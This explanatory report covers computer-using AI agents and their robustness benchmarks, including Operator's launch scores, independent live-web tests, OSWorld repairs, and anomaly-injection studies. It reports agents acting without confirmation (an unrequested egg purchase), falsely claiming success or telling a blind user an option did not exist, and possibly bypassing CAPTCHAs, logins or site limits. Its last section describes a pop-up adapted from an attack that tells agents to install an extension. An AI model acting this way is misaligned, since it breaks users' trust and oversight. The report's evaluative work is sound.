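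Other developers have measured the effect of adding tools on clean tasks. UI-TARS-2 answered 7.0% of the questions in a difficult English web-search benchmark when it could use only the screen, and 29.6% when it could also use a terminal and other tools. On the Chinese version, its score rose from 32.1% to 50.5%. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues simplified an existing agent, which raised its *OSWorld* score from 48.8% to 57.9%. Letting it write and run code then raised the score to 62.6%.

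Tools can also help with training. ByteDance trained one version of UI-TARS-2 on a mix of screen-only tasks and tasks with extra tools. That version did better on screen-only tasks than one trained entirely on them, even though it had half as much screen-only practice. So adding tools to an agent's surroundings can sometimes improve the model too. But an agent that uses a terminal to avoid a banner hasn't become better at closing banners, and it will have the same trouble when a task can only be done on the screen.

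A faster model also leaves less time for the screen to change during a turn. ByteDance cut UI-TARS-2's average turn from 4.0 seconds to 2.5 by storing the numbers inside the model less precisely. If the screen changes unexpectedly once a minute on average, the chance of a change during a turn falls from 6.4% to 4.1%. But the model's *OSWorld* score fell from 47.5% to 44.4%, so on a desktop that rarely changes unexpectedly, the loss of accuracy would probably outweigh the benefit.

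### Bringing in the user

Operator also relied on the user. OpenAI trained its model to ask for confirmation before actions with outside consequences, such as submitting an order or sending an email. On particularly sensitive sites, including email, Operator required the user to watch it work, which OpenAI called *watch mode*. It also asked the user to handle logins and CAPTCHAs. The model declined some tasks, including banking transactions.

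Confirmation limits the damage from an anomaly the agent misses. Suppose a page refresh resets the travel date and the agent doesn't notice. If it stops before "Pay" and shows the user a ticket for Thursday, the user can tell it to choose Friday. The error occurs as often as before, but it doesn't lead to an irreversible purchase if the model asks for confirmation and the user reads the details. Operator failed to ask in the purchase that Rabanser and colleagues cite.

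Watch mode lets the user catch mistakes earlier, but watching takes up much of the time that the agent was meant to save. The user can also catch errors that a final confirmation wouldn't reveal, such as the agent archiving the wrong email before it sends another.

Handing back control at a login page lets the user deal with the anomaly. Suppose an agent attempts 100 ticket purchases, 30 of them on sites that require a login, and succeeds 80% of the time once it is past any login. Without a hand-back, it completes 56 purchases, which is 80% of the 70 that need no login. If the user logs in every time, the agent completes 80 purchases with the same model, but the user is interrupted 30 times.

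After the user hands back control, the agent should look at the screen again before continuing. The user may have landed on an account page instead of the list of trains, or the site may have emptied the form. An agent that resumes its old plan without checking will make the state-tracking errors described earlier.

### Which changes made the model more robust

Sorting the changes by what happens to the anomaly gives the following picture:

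| Change | What happens to the anomaly | Does the model itself become more robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on errors and repairs | The model learns to undo its effects | Probably, for errors like those in training |
| Reinforcement learning on clean tasks | The model meets it only by chance | Little, in the phone experiments |
| Reinforcement learning with disturbances | The model practises dealing with it | Yes for pop-ups, hardly at all for loops |
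| More steps | The agent has more time to recover | No |
| Several attempts and a judge | The system discards attempts that it spoiled | No |
| Text browser or terminal | The agent may never meet it | No |
| Confirmation and watch mode | The user can catch its consequences | No |
| Hand-back at logins and CAPTCHAs | The user deals with it | No, but the model must recognise when to ask |

The answers in the last column concern the model alone. A user who only wants a ticket may not care whether the model closed the banner or the system worked around it, but a developer needs to know because the two kinds of improvement fail in different circumstances. For example, a system that depends on handing control back to a person can't run overnight when nobody is available to help, while a model that has learned to close pop-ups can still close them.

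No developer appears to have published an ablation that separates these causes. OpenAI changed the model, its training and the product around it, and reported results for the combination. The UI-TARS comparison isolates one stage of training, and the Behavior Judge comparison isolates the effect of choosing among attempts, but both used tasks without planted anomalies. To separate the causes, a developer would have to run the same tasks with and without each change, on both clean and disturbed pages. Gan and colleagues did this for training on two small models, and their result suggests that improvement on clean tasks does not reliably predict improvement on disturbed ones.

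Benchmarks also barely test the features that involve the user. In one *OSWorld* demonstration that OpenAI published, the prompt includes the line "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." Qin and colleagues counted a request for help as a declaration that the task was impossible, so an agent that asked for help failed any task that could be done, even if a real user would have typed a password and let it finish.

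The same convention can give an agent credit for getting lost. Some *OSWorld* tasks are impossible, and earlier evaluations treated an agent that ran out of steps as having declared the task impossible. When Lu and colleagues stopped counting unfinished runs this way, the score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 23.5% to 18.2%, a loss of nearly a quarter of its apparent successes.

### Obstacles that are limits

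Some obstacles, unlike cookie banners, are limits that a robust agent should respect by stopping or asking the user. A site may require a CAPTCHA or a login, or restrict how often anyone can search, and an employer may block certain programs.

Training that rewards only the final result doesn't teach this difference. In the group formula above, an attempt that solves a CAPTCHA by itself and one that waits for the user both score 1 if the ticket ends up in the basket. If no user is present during training, the attempt that waits scores 0, and training makes waiting less likely. Removing login pages from the practice tasks, as ByteDance did, avoids this but doesn't teach the agent when to ask. Developers can instead reward the hand-back itself, or train it separately, as OpenAI did with confirmations.

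Run-time changes can make the problem worse. An agent with more steps can try more passwords, which may lock the user's account. Ten parallel attempts can together exceed a site's search limit even if each one stays within it. A terminal may let an agent fetch a page that its browser was not allowed to open. OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-horizon models, which work on a single task for long periods, concerns this broader problem of persistence.

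A tester therefore has to decide in advance which obstacles the agent may remove and which should make it stop. If the test checks only whether the ticket is in the basket, an agent that bypasses the CAPTCHA passes, and one that correctly asks the user fails.

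## What developers claimed and what independent tests found

Developers of computer-using agents supported their claims about success rates with benchmark scores, but gave almost no figures for their claims about robustness, such as an agent's ability to cope with a page that changes unexpectedly. Independent testers have since checked many of the success rates. They have produced much less evidence about robustness, because few of them recorded which anomalies the agents encountered.

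### Retrying, self-correction and "unexpected changes"

When Anthropic opened computer use to developers in October 2024, it said that Claude would correct itself and retry a task when it ran into an obstacle. In January 2025, OpenAI said that Operator's model could "adaptively self-correct when challenges arise" and "adapt to unexpected changes". OpenAI also cautioned that it didn't yet expect the model to perform reliably in all scenarios.

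A single recording of an agent closing a banner and carrying on would make these statements true. Neither company reported how often its agent recovers, which a user buying train tickets would want to know.

The launches later in 2025 focused more on what the products could do. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* quotes OpenAI's line from July, "ChatGPT can now do work for you using its own computer." OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* added that the agent would pause for clarification or confirmation when needed. In October, Google promoted its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model mainly on its benchmark scores and speed.

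An agent can score high on a benchmark and have very poor robustness. If one task in ten has a cookie banner, an agent that fails all of those tasks can still score 90%.

### Operator's scores at launch

OpenAI published scores for Operator's model on three benchmarks. OSWorld and WebArena run on computers and websites that the testers control, while WebVoyager uses live sites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps.

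| Benchmark | Operator's model | Best earlier agent with a general interface | Best earlier web-only agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld* | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| *WebArena* | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

Operator's model scored far higher than earlier agents that could operate any program. Compared with agents built only for browsing, it scored one point higher on WebArena and the same on WebVoyager.

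The test settings, which OpenAI disclosed separately in *CUA eval extra information* (2025), made some of this easier. The model could take up to 200 steps, and its *WebArena* prompts included tips for each website. One tip warned that a menu in the shop's administration pages looks like a dropdown but stays open after a click. Without the warning, an agent might think its click had failed and try again. Such tips reduce the agent's need to work out for itself what has happened, which is the skill that an anomaly tests.

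For *OSWorld*, OpenAI moved the dock (the strip of program icons) from the left side of the screen to the right, which it found "to improve the performance slightly". The 38.1% therefore comes from the more favourable of the two layouts. The improvement also hints that the model was sensitive to a layout change a person would barely notice, but OpenAI doesn't say how much the score changed.

XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains *OSWorld*, later ran the same model on its corrected edition, OSWorld-Verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results kept by a company that makes its own agents, lists the model's scores as 26.0% with 15 steps, 31.3% with 50 and 30.5% with 100. Raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps didn't improve the score, so the higher limit in OpenAI's test probably doesn't explain all of the gap. XLANG Lab had also repaired the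 tasks and written its own software to run the model, and either could have changed the score.

### Ten attempts at each request

OpenAI also gave Operator eight requests and tried each one ten times:

| Request | Successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| Look up bears and their habitats on Britannica | 10 |
| Enter a shopping list in Todoist | 10 |
| Make a Spotify playlist of 1990s songs | 10 |
| Find a deal on a particular soda at Target | 9 |
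| Find a London concert hall, with hints | 8 |
| Type and format text in an online HTML editor | 4 |
| Find a townhouse in Seattle on Redfin | 3 |
| Find the same concert hall, without hints | 3 |

Operator succeeded in 57 of 80 attempts, or 71%, but the average means little because OpenAI chose the requests to illustrate known strengths and weaknesses. The table is more useful for showing how much Operator's success varied by task. It would have seemed dependable to a user who only made playlists, but not to one looking for a house.

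The two concert-hall requests differed only in wording. Both asked for a hall in London that seats 150, costs less than £90 an hour, has parking and is wheelchair accessible. The more successful version also gave the booking's end time and told the agent to check the site's filters. With only ten attempts, a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time even if the hints made no difference. OpenAI still attributed the difference to the wording, and said that reliability can change with the prompt even when the task stays the same.

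This weakness is separate from trouble with anomalies, because the user's wording changed while the page stayed the same. All eight requests used live websites, so the agent may have encountered a banner or a slow page in some attempts, but OpenAI didn't report whether it did.

### Live websites with human judges

The best outside check on Operator's web scores came within months. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) first examined the WebVoyager benchmark, which covers only 15 websites and has many tasks that need little use of the site. They built a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks without doing anything else on the sites.

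Xue and colleagues then collected 300 tasks on 136 live websites, a benchmark they called Online-Mind2Web. The search agent solved only 22% of a sample of these tasks. They told the agents they were evaluating not to use Google and started each one on the right website. At least two people judged every run from its screenshots and actions, and a third settled disagreements.

Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, 26 points below its WebVoyager score. Harder tasks and differences in judging both contributed to the gap. OpenAI had used WebVoyager's automatic method, in which GPT-4o decides whether a run succeeded. When Xue and colleagues applied that method to Operator's runs on their own benchmark, it agreed with the human judges only 76.7% of the time. They found that the method often accepted runs in which the agent wrongly claimed success in its final message.

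The test also shows how fast agents improved. Anthropic's October 2024 agent completed 29.0% of the tasks, about the same as the 30.7% for SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Anthropic's next version, Claude 3.7, completed 56.3%. Operator's lead over Claude 3.7 is small enough to be due to chance.

Xue and colleagues also found some support for the claim that Operator corrects itself. It routinely rechecked what the user had asked for and fixed filters it had missed or set wrongly. But these were its own mistakes rather than disturbances from the website, and the paper gives examples of the corrections without counting them. Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on hard ones. Some of that extra work was exploration that helped it finish.

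Failed runs by Operator, Claude 3.7 and Browser Use took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions or unexpected pop-up windows. Wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of Operator's errors and wrong turns in navigation for 19.6%, so pop-ups weren't obviously the main reason it failed. Operator often overlooked numbers and dates in the request, which fits its poor record with house prices and concert halls. The error categories don't include one for anomalies, so a run spoiled by a pop-up could be counted under any of several categories. Xue and colleagues also left out websites with strong protection against bots.

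Later runs of the same benchmark gave lower scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 12 models with two scaffolds built for web tasks, and the best combination, GPT-5 with SeeAct, scored 42.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.3% with the Browser-Use scaffold, compared with 56.3% for Anthropic's own computer-use version in the earlier test. The websites will have changed between the tests, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model's score with one scaffold is a poor guide to its score with another. Costs varied even more than scores. The GPT-5 run cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 and scored 40.0%.

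### Tasks that users chose

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests that users wrote themselves, rather than on benchmark tasks written so that they could be graded. Users could set up the desktop with their own files, programs and web pages. Two anonymous agents then attempted the request on identical virtual machines. The user watched both, chose the better one and said whether each had done the task correctly.

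After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes on 12 agents. Operator ranked fourth, and users judged 37.4% of its runs correct. They judged about 52% of runs correct for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 49.9% for UI-TARS-1.5. The ranking differed from those on fixed benchmarks. CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, led OSWorld-Verified in July 2025 with 60.8%, but here it came fifth with 41.8% correct, from only 110 votes. Wang and colleagues found that agents with extra tools often chose the wrong tool or misused it on users' requests. The ranking also changed when they separated requests that resembled *OSWorld* tasks from the rest, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better on the *OSWorld*-like requests.

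Voters cared most about whether the agent got the task right. They also preferred agents that corrected themselves and asked sensible questions, even when another agent had completed about as much of the task. But the arena can't measure how often an agent recovers from a given anomaly, because every user set up a different situation.

A 2026 study followed people using an agent in their daily work. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind users an agent that worked with their screen readers, the software that reads a screen aloud. Over three weeks they issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, mostly Microsoft Office. GPT-5 ran the agent during the study, and the researchers later repeated the same commands with four other models:

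| Model | Completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% |

Google's specialised model did worse than GPT-5, a general one. The comparison doesn't fully test Google's claims, because every model received a list of screen elements as well as a screenshot and had to answer in the same format, although some were built to work from screenshots alone. The published margins of error, about three points either way, are also too narrow. They were calculated as if the commands were independent, but eight people issued all of them.

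About a third of the commands were only partly completed. In those cases, GPT-5 completed an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps before failing. When one user wanted custom margins in Word, the agent didn't find the option, which was behind a menu, and told the user it didn't exist. A blind user may have to trust that answer, which a sighted user could check at a glance.

The 52.5% covers only the tasks users were still willing to delegate. After repeated failures, some stopped giving the agent similar work, and some never trusted it with banking or passwords. The rate for everything they wanted done could be lower.

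Other early tests were anecdotal. The day after Operator's release, Zengyi Qin reported in *Failure Modes of OpenAI Operator* (2025) that it had failed all five tasks a group at MIT had tried. It entered a wrong number while editing a photo, couldn't find a numbered question in a textbook and couldn't use some online tools. None of the failures he described involved an anomaly. Qin said the group hadn't selected the tasks because Operator failed them, and he praised Operator's aim. But five tasks are too few to establish a failure rate, and the group had a commercial reason to find Operator's training lacking, because it was working with data vendors to collect training data for such agents.

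The unrequested purchase mentioned earlier is more worrying, because OpenAI says it trained the model to ask before submitting an order. In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery, and it bought a dozen for $31 without asking him. This shows that the safeguard could fail, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often.

### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

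By mid-2025 the testers had problems of their own. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months on some 300 reported faults in *OSWorld*. The faults fell into a few groups:

- Websites had changed or were blocking automated visitors. A car-rental site had added a CAPTCHA, and an internet speed-test site had removed the download button that one task required.
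- Programs and pages loaded too slowly for the set-up. One script pressed the down arrow eight times to place the cursor in a document, which worked only if the document was already open.
- Some instructions had more than one reasonable meaning, such as "fill all blank cells".
- Some grading programs rejected correct work, for example when an agent used a different but equivalent spreadsheet formula.

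XLANG Lab mostly changed the grading programs and left the tasks unchanged where it could. It also routed some traffic through other network addresses, replaced heavily protected websites with similar ones, and made the set-up wait until files had opened.

These repairs made scores easier to compare and a better measure of capability. An agent shouldn't lose marks because a set-up script typed into a document that wasn't there, or because a site no longer offers the download the agent was told to use. But several of the repairs also removed anomalies that an agent would meet on a real rail site, such as CAPTCHAs, slow programs and redesigned pages. As a result, OSWorld-Verified measures robustness less than an unmaintained copy of *OSWorld* would.

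The repairs also make scores from different years harder to compare. An agent's score can rise because the agent improved, because a grader now accepts its answer, or because a site no longer blocks it. A 2026 score and Operator's 38.1% come from different versions of the test, so the rerun, at 30.5% to 31.3%, is a fairer baseline.

### Above the human score

Scores have still risen far above that starting point. On the official list, the best general model in August 2026 was Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which combines a model with extra software and can run code, scored 90.2%. XLANG Lab runs the agents on this list itself, so developers can't choose their own settings, as OpenAI did when it moved the dock.

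The step limit was 100 in all three cases. This limit can change a score substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. With the limit at 100, the best general model scored nearly three times as high as Operator's model.

Most entries come from a single run, and the list shows a standard deviation of 0.0 for them only because there was no second run to compare. Holo3, which was run twice, had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the 2.6-point gap between the two Claude models may not reflect a real difference.

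OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 72.4% for people. The benchmark's official list had no entry for GPT-5.4 in August. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast agents work, notes that several developers have reported above-human scores on the benchmark.

The 72.4% human score comes from students who didn't know the software and attempted the tasks before the repairs, so claims of "above human" performance need caution. People might do better on the repaired tasks, because clearer instructions and fairer graders would help them too, and someone who uses the software every day probably would. These differences could more easily explain GPT-5.4's lead of 2.6 points, or about ten tasks, than a score of 86%.

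None of these results establishes robustness, because the leaderboard has no scores for the same tasks with an anomaly added. In the phone experiments described earlier, training on clean tasks helped much less when there were interruptions. An 86% score could mean that the newest agents are much more robust than Operator or that they have improved mostly on undisturbed pages.

A more capable agent completes more tasks on disturbed pages, even if it is no more robust. If cookie banners and slow pages halved every agent's success rate, an agent that scores 31% on clean tasks would score 15.5% on disturbed ones, and an agent that scores 86% would score 43%. Both would have a retention ratio of 0.5, but the second would complete nearly three times as many disturbed tasks.

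In July 2025, when the best score was 60.8%, XLANG Lab similarly listed "robust error recovery" and adapting to interface changes among the remaining challenges.

### Finished tasks and partial credit

*OSWorld* tasks take a person about two minutes. The 108 tasks in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, take a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, gathering receipts from email and a bank account, finding the employee's details in an old report, and dealing with a new email that arrives halfway through and changes the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask the user, who is played by another AI model.

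The benchmark reports two scores. *Full completion* is the share of tasks in which everything is right at the end. *Partial credit* is the average share of points earned, with about 27 checkpoints per task. The best agent at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit, at roughly $72 per task. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% and earned 49.5% in partial credit.

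The two scores answer different questions. If completed tasks earn full marks, Opus 4.8 must have averaged about 43% on the ones it didn't complete:

(54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) = 0.43

Partly finished work is sometimes useful. A half-finished spreadsheet may save its owner an hour, but a half-finished expense claim may be useless. Buying a ticket with every detail right except the date is worse than not buying one.

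Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Much of the drop to 20.6% must come from length, since longer tasks offer more chances to fail. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task longer than 163 minutes. The researchers say that agents lost track of the user's conditions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked and skipped the final check, but rarely had trouble with basic clicking.

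The agents also spent little effort correcting their own mistakes. When the researchers sorted the agents' activity by purpose, recovery and repair together made up less than 7% for every model they examined. The agents failed most of their tasks, so a lack of mistakes is unlikely to explain the low share. The figures come from one run per model and don't prove that more checking would have helped.

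*OSWorld 2.0* deliberately includes some disturbances. Six tasks have a screen that keeps changing, including a booking page with a moving pop-up, and in ten tasks new messages arrive while the agent works. These messages are more like a change of instructions than a cookie banner. XLANG Lab runs the websites itself, partly to avoid bot checks and layout changes. The benchmark has no version of the booking page without the pop-up, so it can't give a retention ratio.

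Scores have risen since June. As of 3 September, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6%. These scores include partial credit, so they are not comparable with the 20.6%. The official leaderboard hasn't changed since 25 June, so Yutori gathered the later results from elsewhere. Yutori also ranks its own model, at 65.2%, and supplied some of that model's results.

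Partial credit alone doesn't show how many tasks Fable 5.1 finished. It completed about 61% of them if its unfinished tasks averaged 43% credit, as those of Opus 4.8 did, but about 26% if they averaged 70%.

### What became of Operator and agent mode

OpenAI no longer offers Operator or its successor, ChatGPT agent. About six months after the launch of ChatGPT agent, The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* cited a report by The Information that weekly users had fallen from four million to under one million. Many users didn't know what the agent was for or that it existed, and problems with speed, reliability and security also contributed to the fall. The report doesn't separate the effects of these causes, so the fall is weak evidence about reliability.

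OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks across a user's apps and files, on 9 July 2026. Days later, the company withdrew its web browser after ten months, Hale reported in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026). The help page for agent mode now reads "ChatGPT agent is no longer available" and directs users to ChatGPT Work. Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent (Now ChatGPT Work)* (2026), a guide from November, also describes agent mode as retired for everyone.

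According to that guide, ChatGPT Work uses connected apps where it can and a cloud browser for supported public websites when no app is suitable. It still asks the user to approve important actions. Like the text browser in ChatGPT agent, connected apps may let the agent avoid some anomalies.

It may also have removed users' way of getting past login pages. One user wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)* that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't continue once the site asked for a login, because the user couldn't take over the browser. This is a single complaint, and OpenAI may have changed the product since.

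## Measuring robustness by injecting anomalies

Robustness tests run the same tasks with and without an anomaly, unlike the benchmarks behind the developers' scores. The results of these tests depend on how the tester introduces the anomaly and counts successes.

### Running every task twice

For a fair comparison, the two runs must use the same tasks, starting state, model, scaffold and step limit, and differ only in the anomaly. The tester also has to check that the task is still possible with the anomaly present, ideally by having a person do it. The step limit must allow for the extra actions needed to handle the anomaly. If the train ticket task takes twelve actions and the limit is twelve, an agent that correctly uses one click to close the banner will run out of steps before it finishes.

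Each task then falls into one of four groups, and the tester counts the tasks in each:

| | Succeeds with the anomaly | Fails with the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on a clean screen | a | b |
| Fails on a clean screen | c | d |

The retention ratio R follows from these counts:

R = (a + c) / (a + b)

Some testers instead report a / (a + b), the share of clean successes that the agent repeats when disturbed. This differs from R because agents vary from run to run, and it can make an erratic agent look fragile. Suppose an agent has an even chance of success on each of 100 tasks and banners don't affect it. About 25 tasks will land in each group. R is then about 1, as it should be, but the share of repeated successes is only about 0.5.

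The same counts give a rough check on whether a fall in success could be luck:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If z is above about 2, chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

### What recorded screens can show

The easiest way to present an agent with an anomaly is to show it a recording. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned recordings of volunteers' ordinary computer use into 5,318 tasks from 392 websites and Windows programs. Only 200 of the tasks contain an anomaly. The seven types are a click that has no effect, a login page, a CAPTCHA, an advert, a cookie banner, a slow page and a lost connection.

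At each step, the agent sees the recorded screenshot and has to match the recorded action and position. It can also answer "wait" or ask a person for help. An agent that asks for help at a CAPTCHA can therefore get full marks.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.61% of a sample of ordinary tasks and 4.73% of tasks with anomalies. CogAgent, another model trained to operate screens, completed 14.38% and 2.14%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.22 and 0.15, but these aren't retention ratios because the two sets contain different tasks. GPT-4o chose the right action almost as often with anomalies (55.07% of steps) as without (56.26%), but it gave the right position in only about 2% of steps and completed almost no tasks in either set.

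Recordings can't show whether an agent can recover from a mistake. After a wrong click, the agent gets the next recorded screenshot, as if it had clicked correctly. On the Chinese site 58.com, for example, UI-TARS met an unexpected login page and chose to click "58.com". Yang and colleagues expect this would have led to an endless loop of redirections on the live site, but in the test the agent never had to find its way out. An agent also fails the task if it dismisses a banner by a different route from the volunteer's. Recorded screens are best for testing whether an agent recognises an anomaly and knows what kind of response it needs.

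### Interrupting a live phone

*D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupts agents on a simulated Android phone, where a wrong response has consequences. Its 152 tasks cover eight popular apps, including Amazon, Weibo and Google Maps. Before each step, the software searches the list of on-screen elements for keywords. For example, if a map app shows at least three of "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine", the software opens a dialog requesting permission to use the phone's location. Accepting takes the agent to the settings page, and refusing closes the app.

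After every action, a program checks the screen for a sign of success, such as a button that now reads "Liked", so the agent can still pass if it takes a detour or corrects a mistake. People then review the program's verdicts.

The published percentages imply these counts:

| Model | Solved without interruption | Solved with interruption | Solved both times | Retention ratio | Share of clean successes repeated |
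|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 105 | 92 | 70 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 122 | 104 | 90 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | 77 | 60 | 37 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 70 | 56 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 91 | 41 | 36 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Chen and colleagues rank the models by the last column, which they call the robust success rate. They conclude that the two models trained specifically to operate screens, UI-TARS and AgentCPM, are the least robust. By retention ratio, AgentCPM is also among the least robust, but UI-TARS ranks ahead of Qwen, a general model.

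The difference comes from chance. UI-TARS solved 23 tasks with interruptions that it had failed without them, and interruptions can hardly have helped it that often. Many of the 40 tasks it failed only when interrupted were therefore probably chance too, but the robust success rate counts all 40 as damage. GPT-4o lost 35 tasks and gained 22, so z is 13/√57, or 1.7, and its whole decline could be chance. For the other four models, z is above 2.

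Most of the interruptions were messages about the network (42.8%) or about low battery and overheating (28.3%), which an agent can often just close. Chen and colleagues therefore also tried dialogs that were harder to dismiss. When a dialog offered a choice such as "Close", Qwen completed 96% of the tasks it had completed without interruptions, and AgentCPM 82%. When the only button was one like "Install Now", the agent had to go through with the installation and find its way back, and the shares fell to 41% for Qwen and 9% for AgentCPM. The percentages are consistent with small samples of different sizes (25 of 26 tasks and 26 of 63 for Qwen), so the tasks probably differed too, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

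Crashes caused a subtler problem. When an app crashed after GPT-4o had typed a search term, the agent reopened it and returned to the search page, but pressed the search button without retyping the term. The box now held a suggested term instead. A recording couldn't have produced this error, because the error depends on what the agent did before the crash and on what the crash erased.

The same experiments show why a retention ratio should be reported with the success rates. Gemini's ratio was 0.85 when it could take button coordinates from the list of elements. With screenshots alone, the ratio rose to 0.91, but Gemini completed only 41% of the interrupted tasks, compared with 68% when it had the list.

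### Nine disturbances on a desktop

Sun and colleagues tested desktop agents by running each of the nine disturbances in *AgentHijack* on all 369 *OSWorld* tasks. Five of the disturbances are visual. Four of these only edit the screenshot, by pasting in a pop-up, halving the image's width and height, scattering 50 red stars over it or adding a subtitle. The fifth opens an extra program. Two more are unexpected operations at the third step, when the software clicks a random button or minimises every window. The last two are environment errors, present from the start, in which the software blocks the computer's internet connection or locks its screen.

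The nine models had these success rates:

| Model | Clean | With pop-ups | Retention with pop-ups | Mean of the nine | Retention on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21% | 10.28% | 0.42 | 18.13% | 0.75 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38% | 15.51% | 0.69 | 16.36% | 0.73 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.20% | 13.09% | 0.81 | 12.80% | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.99% | 1.86% | 0.17 | 7.08% | 0.64 |
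| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 5.20% | 0.64 | 5.56% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38% | 1.44% | 0.27 | 3.51% | 0.65 |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.24% | 0.86% | 0.20 | 2.92% | 0.69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23% | 1.41% | 0.33 | 2.26% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.97% | 0.77% | 0.19 | 1.37% | 0.35 |

The averages that Sun and colleagues print are a little higher (18.74% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B) because they include the clean run.

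Ratios for the general models mean little because these models had very low success rates even on clean screens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 16 tasks on clean screens and about five with pop-ups. The same model had completed 56.3% of the live web tasks in the study by Xue and colleagues, where it used Anthropic's own computer-use software. In the pop-up study, it had to write Python code with coordinates estimated from a large screenshot, and finish within 10 or 15 steps (the paper gives both limits). This setup probably accounts for much of its low score.

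When a paper gives only success rates, a tester can still estimate how uncertain a ratio is. If p₀ is the clean rate, p₁ the disturbed rate and n the number of tasks, the 95% interval runs roughly from R × e^(−1.96s) to R × e^(1.96s), where

s = √[(1 − p₀)/(n × p₀) + (1 − p₁)/(n × p₁)]

For GPT-4o with pop-ups, this gives 0.10 to 0.69, which is almost useless. It gives 0.30 to 0.60 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 0.57 to 1.15 for UI-TARS-7B-DPO. The formula treats the two runs as independent, but they share the same tasks, so the real intervals are probably narrower and the gap between the two UI-TARS models is unlikely to be due to chance.

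That gap reverses their order. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is the better agent on clean screens, by eight points, and the worse one with pop-ups, by almost three. A developer choosing between them would need to know how common pop-ups are. If a share q of tasks has one, the two models complete equally many when

24.21 − 13.93q = 16.20 − 3.11q

which makes q about 0.74. The newer model remains the better choice unless pop-ups like these affect about three quarters of tasks.

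### What the nine disturbances measure

The three UI-TARS models had enough clean successes for a comparison of the disturbances. These are their retention ratios:

| Disturbance | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B-DPO | UI-TARS-7B-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red stars | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Subtitle | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Accidental click | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| No internet connection | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
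| Windows minimised | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Extra program open | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Half-size image | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Locked screen | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Pop-up | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Unlike a cookie banner, the pop-up exists only in the picture the agent receives, so no click can close it, and a click on it lands on whatever is underneath. Its default text also asks the agent to click at given coordinates to install an extension. Sun and colleagues took the design from a published attack on agents. The low ratios therefore partly reflect agents following a misleading instruction, which is a matter for security testing, and they don't show how well the agents close ordinary pop-ups.

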